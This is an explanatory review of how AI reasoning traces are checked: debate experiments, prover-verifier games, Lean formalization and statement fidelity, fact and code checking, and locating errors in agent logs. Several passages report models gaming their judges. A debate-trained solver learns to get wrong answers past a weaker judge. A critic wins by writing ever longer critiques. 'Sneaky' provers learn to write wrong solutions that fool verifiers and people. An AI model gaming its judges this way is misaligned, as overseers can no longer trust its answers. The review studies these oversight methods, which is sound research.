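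Without stability, an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. So when the protocol errs, it tends to reject sound arguments rather than accept flawed ones. These theorems are about idealised players and a judge who answers the final small question correctly, not about real models. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

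### Debates with human judges

Two recent experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The study ran 448 sessions of each method.

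Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and gave them less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, taking three short turns for each. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic.

| Correct judgements | Debate: before | Debate: after | One adviser: before | One adviser: after |
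|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The larger gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if reading the debate had only made people guess at random. Its final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. The first experiment collected more judgements, but debate clearly beat consultancy only for people with mainstream views, by 15.2 percentage points. For the sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

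The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it should, because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer in about half the sessions, whatever the model itself would have said. In ordinary use, a model usually defends its own answer, which is wrong less often than that. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who began with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it stayed right only 49.3% of the time.

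Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After reading a debate, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When several people's judgements were combined, with more weight for the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

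Rhetoric can sway judges even when both sides argue their case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a device such as extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. The researchers gave the device to the side naming the true culprit as often as to the side accusing an innocent suspect. It moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The average effect of such devices is probably smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also didn't test one-sided arguments, so the results don't show whether having an opponent weakens the effect.

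### Debates with AI judges

Many earlier experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped partly because the debaters could quote from it. Someone checking a trace can usually see all of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this situation with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which is the average of its F1 for correct and for incorrect solutions.

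| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be chance. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If the critic supplies an input on which a program fails, that input is much more useful to a judge that runs the program on it than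 to one that only notes the disagreement.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a reader can probably get most of the benefit from one critique by a separate model, as long as they test the objection.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A less combative format may suit weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while the stronger ones did about 3% worse.

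Models trained to win debates may learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems to play both solver and critic before a weaker judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. A solver rewarded for answers that were actually correct reached 77.3%.

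But in early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solver was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Their judge also ruled only on the final answer. Under that rule, a critic who exposed the bad step in the friends trace should lose, because the conclusion is true. When a debate is meant to check an argument, the judge has to decide whether the argument proves the claim.

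### Training a solver to write text that is easier to check

Prover-verifier games leave out the opponent at the time of checking and use one during training instead. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played such a game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct from examples with known answers.
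2. A much larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. A new verifier learns from a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The aim is text that is convincing only when it is correct. Unlike the fixed program that checks a Self-Proving model, this verifier is trained and has not been proven sound.

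The researchers then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Training the prover only to get correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and many more of them were correct.

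The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as the rounds went on, although this comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. The result suggests that solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool a hurried person, and that the same training produces a model that is good at fooling both. Training worked with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with one that had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

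Provers that wrote clearer text were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover from the game solved about 60% of the school problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. They propose dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier, with a penalty if it changes the answer. In their tests, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems, the translated solutions on 56.9%, and a prover from the ordinary game on 22.3%. The ordinary prover's lower score may be partly because it had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof.

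Kim and Lee found that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't test whether people could check it more accurately.

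## Turning a trace into a machine-checked proof

The verifiers in these games are trained models and can be wrong. A reader who needs more certainty can have the solution formalized, which means rewriting the claim and its proof in a language exact enough for an ordinary program to check every inference. Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians.

Formalization used to be too slow for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took from 2003 to 2014. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days (Fukui, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions for checking a paper that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

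### How Lean checks a proof

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the process, which has three stages:

1. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof in Lean. The proof usually consists of *tactics*, which are short commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify".
2. Lean runs the tactics and builds a *proof term*, a complete record of every inference.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof term against fixed rules and a short list of axioms.

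The proof term is a program. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel checks that each function in the program is given the kind of input it expects, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't multiply a number by a name.

For the proof itself, the reader only has to trust the kernel. If a model invents a lemma or a tactic has a bug, the kernel rejects the resulting proof term because it doesn't type-check.

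The trace about friends would fail at its last step. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, contains the pigeonhole principle as a lemma, and using it requires a proof that there are fewer boxes than objects. The trace has n boxes and n objects, so the translator would have to prove that n < n, which is false.

Formalization can also expose a missing step. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written sixty pages arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought the argument was probably wrong but didn't look for the error, and advised formalizing it. The manuscript showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the argument needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. The polynomial t² + 1, for example, isn't the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number.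 Lean didn't identify this gap. Fukui noticed it after having to state the stronger claim as a separate hypothesis to finish the formal proof, because the sixty pages contained no proof of that claim.

### What a person still has to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person has to judge whether that statement means what the original question asked, which is the problem of statement fidelity. The claim about friends could look like this in Lean:

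```
theorem friends (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 2)
    (F : Fin n → Fin n → Prop)
    (sym : ∀ a b, F a b → F b a)
    (irr : ∀ a, ¬ F a a) :
    ∃ a b, a ≠ b ∧
      Set.ncard {c | F a c} = Set.ncard {c | F b c}
```

F a b means a counts b as a friend. The line *sym* makes friendship mutual, and *irr* rules out being your own friend. The last two lines state the conclusion, that two different people have the same number of friends.

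The statement is false without *sym*, as the earlier example of liking showed. It is also false without *irr*, since Ana's only friend could be herself while Ben has none. The English version omits *irr* because readers assume it.

These two mistakes are fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement and the formalization gets stuck. An opposite kind of mistake is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants the special case where everyone is friends with everyone, and adds the hypothesis

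```
(all : ∀ a b, F a b)
```

This also covers the case where a and b are the same person, so it makes everyone their own friend, which *irr* forbids. No group can meet both conditions, so the theorem no longer applies to any group. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem now has a very short proof, and so does the opposite conclusion, that no two people have the same number of friends. A reader can guard against this by asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

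A statement's meaning can also depend on definitions elsewhere. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Some definitions are far longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose original proof no one person has followed. According to Buzzard's Xena post, understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is the proof itself. A mistake in defining one of the groups on the list would probably leave the real group off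 it, which would make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list.

The axioms are the easiest part to check, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Most proofs in Mathlib need at most three standard ones. If the author left a step unproved with the placeholder "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom. Any other unfamiliar axiom needs an explanation.

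Even experts often get statements wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people formalized and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked them for errors. They found mistakes in the formal versions of 11 theorems and, for 7 others, an assumption missing from the published paper, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. So AI models can help a lot with checking statements, though people still had to decide which of the reported problems were real.

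Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends running AI-written code in isolation, because in theory it could delete the user's files.

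### Checking only some of the steps

A reader who doesn't need a full formal proof can formalize part of a trace. In *Safe* (2025), a model translates each step into Lean, an automated prover tries to prove it, and the step gets one of four labels depending on the outcome. The researchers report that the method worked across various models and sets of maths problems, and they collected 30,809 formal statements of steps for others to use.

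If a step has been translated correctly, a proof of it is strong evidence that the step is correct. Failing to find a proof is harder to interpret, because the step may be false, too hard for the prover, or badly translated.

The result also depends on which premises the translator includes. If the translator includes only the claims that step 4 of the friends trace uses, the step becomes the false statement that among any n people with n possible values, two share a value. If the translator also includes the question's condition that friendship is mutual, the step becomes true. A strong prover could then prove it with an argument that the trace doesn't contain, and the error would go unnoticed.

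*VeryTrace* (2026) translates the whole trace into a structured language simpler than Lean, then checks its structure, its constraints, each step and the conclusion. If any check fails, the model receives a description of the error and writes a new solution, up to a set number of times. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), VeryTrace itself checks the calculations, the dependencies between steps and the conclusion, and a second model judges the rest. The verdict on what remains is therefore only as reliable as that second model.

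Repeated attempts make this weakness worse. Suppose the check passes 15% of flawed solutions, and a model that can't solve the problem makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one flawed solution passes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. By contrast, Lean's kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement however many times a model tries, unless the model finds a bug in the kernel.

Running only the arithmetic as code takes less work, but it misses errors in setting up the problem, like the one in the earlier trace about the discounted coat.

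*KAPPA* (2026) combines Lean with AI agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. After researchers corrected a false lemma in their paper, the system rechecked only that lemma, which took 17 minutes and cost $5.06. But the agent that wrote up the findings made errors in every run, such as recommending a correction that no reviewer had proposed. A separate fact check caught these errors before delivery. A reader who receives a summary of a formal check should therefore ask for the Lean output too.

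### Two OpenAI results and how people received them

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two OpenAI results from 2026 that show what a formal proof adds and what it leaves open.

The first is the unit distance counterexample from May. On the day of the announcement, the outside mathematicians published their shorter version and explained which known results it built on. One of them, Will Sawin, later worked out an explicit constant. The original construction took less than five pages, according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, and mathematicians accepted the result within weeks because they could read it.

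On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The proofs had no unproved steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms, and OpenAI supplied the files needed to check them with a second kernel. However, the project's own records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also points out. Apparently no human expert had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

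One of the ten disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. From any group, mathematicians can build an algebra of operators called its von Neumann algebra, and two different groups sometimes have the same one. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens when a group has two properties. The first, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI needed two different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

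The next day J. L. Nielsen published a critique saying that one of OpenAI's groups had neither property. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, a Chinese news article, lists three possible explanations for how Lean could still have accepted the proof:

- The proof might cover only part of the group. The kernel rules this out, because the theorem is about the whole group and Lean accepts a lemma only where its conditions hold.
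- The group in the Lean code might not be the one in OpenAI's written explanation. The explanation would then be wrong, but the conjecture would still be false, since any suitable pair of groups refutes it.
- The Lean definition of property (T) might not match Kazhdan's. This would be serious, and the kernel can't detect it.

The important part of the dispute was about a definition. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement defines ICC in the standard way. They raise one question about property (T). Lean sorts objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets, and the statement considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This restriction is harmless for countable groups like these, because if such a group lacks property (T), the property already fails on a Hilbert space with a countable basis, and every universe contains a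 copy of that space.

A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent mistake in its group theory. It seemed to be machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. But four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved, and some people were asking language models which side was right.

The dispute seems never to have formally ended. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, was still sharing the critique's abstract on 13 September, according to which the conjecture remains open. Other evidence settles the mathematical question. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture, and had a draft proof before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also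 describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main August results, and the reference site MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved.

In the same audit, one reviewer mistakenly reported an error in a formula from another of the August results. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer withdrew the criticism after looking at the original page.

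### How a formal statement can miss the question

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would have to read to judge the August statements. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement has only 223 lines.

The short files are harder to read than their size suggests, because they contain 218 local definitions. These were written for the files rather than taken from Mathlib, whose definitions many people have already examined. The Connes statement has 22 of them, including its own versions of property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. Few people know that subject and also read Lean fluently.

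Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch to look for. Several of their examples come from Flyspeck, the project that formalized the Kepler conjecture.

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | Flyspeck limits a packing's density in a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, where c can differ between packings. The intended claim needs one c for all of them. |
| A substitute for the original claim | Flyspeck replaces density as a limit with a statement about finite containers. |
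| Local definitions | The August statements define 218 notions for themselves. |
| A narrower range | The Connes statement considers Hilbert spaces in only one universe. |
| A condition met by a doubtful construction | In the Connes dispute, critics questioned whether the lemmas about ICC covered the groups in the theorem. |
| A special encoding of computation | A result on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of problems. |

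The first kind is easy to overlook in English too, where "everyone has a friend" and "someone is everyone's friend" differ only in the order of "every" and "some". The second kind can be legitimate. Thomas Hales, who led Flyspeck, declared the substitution, but a reader still has to check that the original claim follows from the substituted one.

The fifth kind of doubt seems misplaced, because the kernel checks whether a lemma applies to the object in the theorem. Such a doubt is about a definition, or about whether the written explanation describes the same object.

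Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this reading entirely. To compare a formal statement with a question, a program needs the question in formal terms, and someone then has to judge whether that version is faithful. This seems right, but it doesn't mean every statement needs a new specialist, because people can agree on a formal statement before anyone proves it. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, existed well before the proof of November 2026.

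Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean took care. The hypothesis is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The function has no finite value at 1, but in Lean it must have one. Buzzard and a colleague noticed that if this value were zero, an early version of the formal hypothesis would be trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

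People can also connect a formal statement to simpler ones. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland used separately formalized equivalences to link the proved hypothesis to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that don't involve zeros of the zeta function.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Buzzard's Xena post, about 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4.

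In December, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, and a reader still has to check the written argument for that claim.

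### A correct Lean proof can come with a wrong trace

Even when the formal statement matches the question, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. Suppose a model returns the four-line trace about friends along with a Lean proof that handles the missing case. The Lean proof is correct, but the trace is still faulty. A student who learned from the trace could wrongly conclude that whenever n objects are placed in n boxes, two of them must share a box.

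In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) have a model write a proof in English and then in Lean. A person checks that the two versions have the same premises and conclusion, and Lean checks everything in between. They note that, if all goes well, this guarantees the Lean proof but not the English one. They warn that a faulty English proof would be very hard to catch, because people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified".

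*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a correct Lean proof is useful even if nobody can follow it, because it establishes that a statement is true. But the paper warns that if people accept a wrong written proof because the Lean proof is correct, they would have a false idea of why the statement is true, and future AI models would train on the error. It adds that no AI system can yet guarantee a translation that is faithful at every step.

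According to Kallel and El Louadi, Mao and colleagues (2026) address this second question directly by asking whether formal proofs of theorems from Euclid's *Elements* follow the same reasoning as the originals.

A reader who wants to check the trace itself can ask for a Lean proof with the same structure. Each main claim of the trace becomes a lemma, and its proof may use only the claims that the trace cites for it. The reader then compares each lemma with the trace. This takes more work than comparing a single theorem, but it would have exposed step 4.

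### Whether a proof that nobody understands should convince

The October release revived an old argument about what proofs are for. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and use its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts and raise three objections to relying on Lean.

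The first objection is that somebody has to check the definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. It holds for a cube, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians needed about a hundred years to work out which solids to exclude. Supporters of formalization accept this objection. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want a large formalization effort but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage.

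Second, somebody has to check the proof checker itself. In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs in Lean's kernel. According to DeMillo and Lipton, both the kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

Their third objection would apply even if the software were perfect. They argue that people value a proof because they can learn its methods and use them elsewhere, and that a proof no one can read teaches them nothing.

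In a related argument, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede hold in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They say its special value is that readers can, in principle, go through it themselves, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman would claim to know they are true only after studying the arguments and being convinced by them.

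Human review, the alternative to a machine-checked proof, has never guaranteed correctness for long proofs. Fukui recalls that after years of work, the referees of the original Kepler proof were reportedly only "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. The formal proof removed that doubt. Human readers also trust one another, since few check every step of every result they use.

A Lean proof differs from an ordinary appeal to authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, using software written by different people. It also avoids Easwaran's objection to rerunning random tests, because everyone who runs a Lean proof checks the same argument. But Friedman is right that they still have to trust the software and don't follow the argument themselves.

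The kernel bugs are a real weakness, and developers have responded by improving the checkers. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that a public comparison now covers 36 checkers for Lean. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Someone has to check that proof too, so some trust is still needed, but an error would now have to get past several programs, at least one of them with much stronger guarantees. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to.

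DeMillo and Lipton also overstate how much a reader has to trust. They include the model's private reasoning in what must be trusted, but if the model reasons badly, the kernel rejects the proof. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as evidence that the process is fragile. According to Buzzard's Xena post, OpenAI had retracted three papers by mid-November because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

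The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest case for accepting machine-checked results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released more than 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, along with a four-page note in which Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two organisations that look after Lean and Mathlib then certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

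People then began to understand the proof. Five days after the release, someone published a version about 150 times shorter. Other mathematicians wrote a 265-page guide, though it assumes 13 claims in the central argument without proof. Three proposed a joint project to produce a proof that people can read. Fukui calls what remains to be explained an "understanding debt". On this view, De Toffoli and Duede have identified something valuable that the Lean proof lacks, but that is no reason to doubt the theorem.

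Fukui limits this reply to famous problems with an agreed formal statement. For most results, whoever writes the proof also chooses the statement, so someone else has to examine the statement before readers can learn much from the Lean proof.

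## Checking traces about facts, code and agents' actions

A program can check a mathematical proof because every premise and every rule is available to it. Most questions people ask AI systems don't come with a complete set of premises and rules. A trace about history or medicine may start from a false premise, which nobody can detect from the trace alone. Its inferences also usually allow exceptions. If a museum opens at 10 on weekdays and today is Tuesday, it's reasonable to conclude that the museum will be open at 11, but the conclusion is wrong if today is a public holiday. A reader therefore has to judge how likely an exception is.

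AI agents are models that work through tools such as a browser or a command line, so a step in their traces may also be an action. If an agent refunds the wrong customer at step 12, correcting its reasoning at step 13 does not undo the refund.

### Separating facts from inferences

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) separate whether a source supports a step from whether the step follows from earlier ones. In one of their examples, a model gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from those figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

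The REVEAL dataset contains 1,002 answers from three language models, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. They judged the inferences separately, assuming the facts were right. Of the answers, 77.3% had at least one step that the paragraphs did not fully support, while only 18.5% had a logically wrong step. The models are several years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

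An unsupported step may still be true. When the researchers examined 40 steps that the paragraphs didn't support, they found that 19 were false and 21 were true. Some of the paragraphs were irrelevant, and others left out background knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. A reader who finds no source for a claim should treat it as unresolved and look further if the answer depends on it.

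The automatic checkers that Jacovi and colleagues tested were better at judging facts than inferences. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best scores were 88.4 for facts and 77.6 for inferences. The checkers judged whole answers more accurately when they checked each step and rejected the answer if any step failed. Google's PaLM 2 scored 76.4 this way, compared with 61.9 when it gave a single verdict. Checking steps separately hadn't helped with mathematical proofs. It may work better here because the answers averaged only 3.4 steps and a reader can often look up a fact without the rest of the argument.

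Confirming that the cited facts appear in the source isn't enough, because the conclusion may not follow from them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue against the true claim that one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT correctly said that there were proposals for future missions, but wrongly concluded that more than one spacecraft had visited. It also claimed that "more than 13" was wrong because Neptune has 14 known moons, which is the correct number but supports the original claim.

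Si and colleagues wanted to know whether such explanations help people check claims. They recruited 80 people, in five groups, to judge 20 difficult claims each. The table shows how often three of the groups were right:

| What people saw with the claim | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
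| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Explanations took less than half as long to read as the passages and led to about the same accuracy overall. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had seen neither. Showing arguments for and against the claim reduced this harm, though people were still no more accurate than with the passages.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was GPT-3.5, which got 22% of the claims wrong. One-sided arguments did much less harm in the more recent experiment on false trust.

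AI checkers may do worse in factual fields too. In the earlier tests of error-tracing methods, they found the first wrong step much less often in medical traces than in school maths.

### What tests, type checks and reading establish about code

Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders of 100 euros or more, and an agent writes a function that drops the fee when the total is *greater than* 100. There are several ways to check it:

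- *Tests* run the code on chosen inputs. The function passes with totals of 50 and 150 and fails only at exactly 100. A passed test shows that the code gave the expected result for that input, on that machine. If the agent misread the request and also wrote the tests, the tests may repeat the misreading.
- *Type checks* examine the code without running it, to make sure that values are of the right kind, for example that the total is a number and not a piece of text. They cover every input, but only for this limited property. The faulty function passes.
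- *Reading the change* lets a person compare the code with the request and notice that "greater than" should be "at least". The reader can also ask whether the checkout page uses the new function at all. But people overlook things, and it is hard to predict from a few changed lines how a large program will behave.

A function can pass all its own tests even if nothing in the program calls it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), which reviewed 263 coding-agent failures, gives this problem its own category. It also recorded cases in which an agent tested a substitute for the part of the program that people use. At least one test should therefore use the program as a user would, in this case by placing an order for exactly 100 euros.

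When a test fails, the test itself may be at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* measured how well AI judges could tell an agent's mistake from a defect in the task. Some judges could only read the records, while others could also run the code. The best one, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access to a test environment, had an agreement score of 0.833 with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task, and the benefit of running the code depended on the model.

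As in the earlier debates about programs, an AI reviewer's objection is most useful when it includes an input that the reader can run the code on.

### Finding the decisive mistake in an agent's log

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where something goes wrong, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and carry on to a wrong result. The person reading the agent's log then has to find the *decisive mistake*, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

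*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. At step 12 one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16 another agent compared the lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and used the film below it instead. The team answered five instead of six at step 19, but the decisive mistake was the omission at step 16.

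This example comes from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In early tests, leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate, according to *AgenTracer*. By June 2026, *FALAT* (2026) reported finding the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated agent teams and 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones.

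In DeFA, published in October, a model maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then follows each suspected error back to its source and forward to its effects. The table compares DeFA with simpler methods, all using GLM-5.2. Deng and colleagues took 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step | Who&When Pro: within three steps |
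|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Judge one step after another | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

DeFA is much better at naming the exact step than a model that reads the whole log, but that model gets within three steps almost as often as DeFA does. That may be enough for someone who will read that part of the log anyway.

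Scores are far higher on *Who&When Pro*, probably because of how its makers produced the failures. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by planting an error in a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers kept only errors that turned success into failure. This makes each run's label reliable, but planted errors can be easy to spot.

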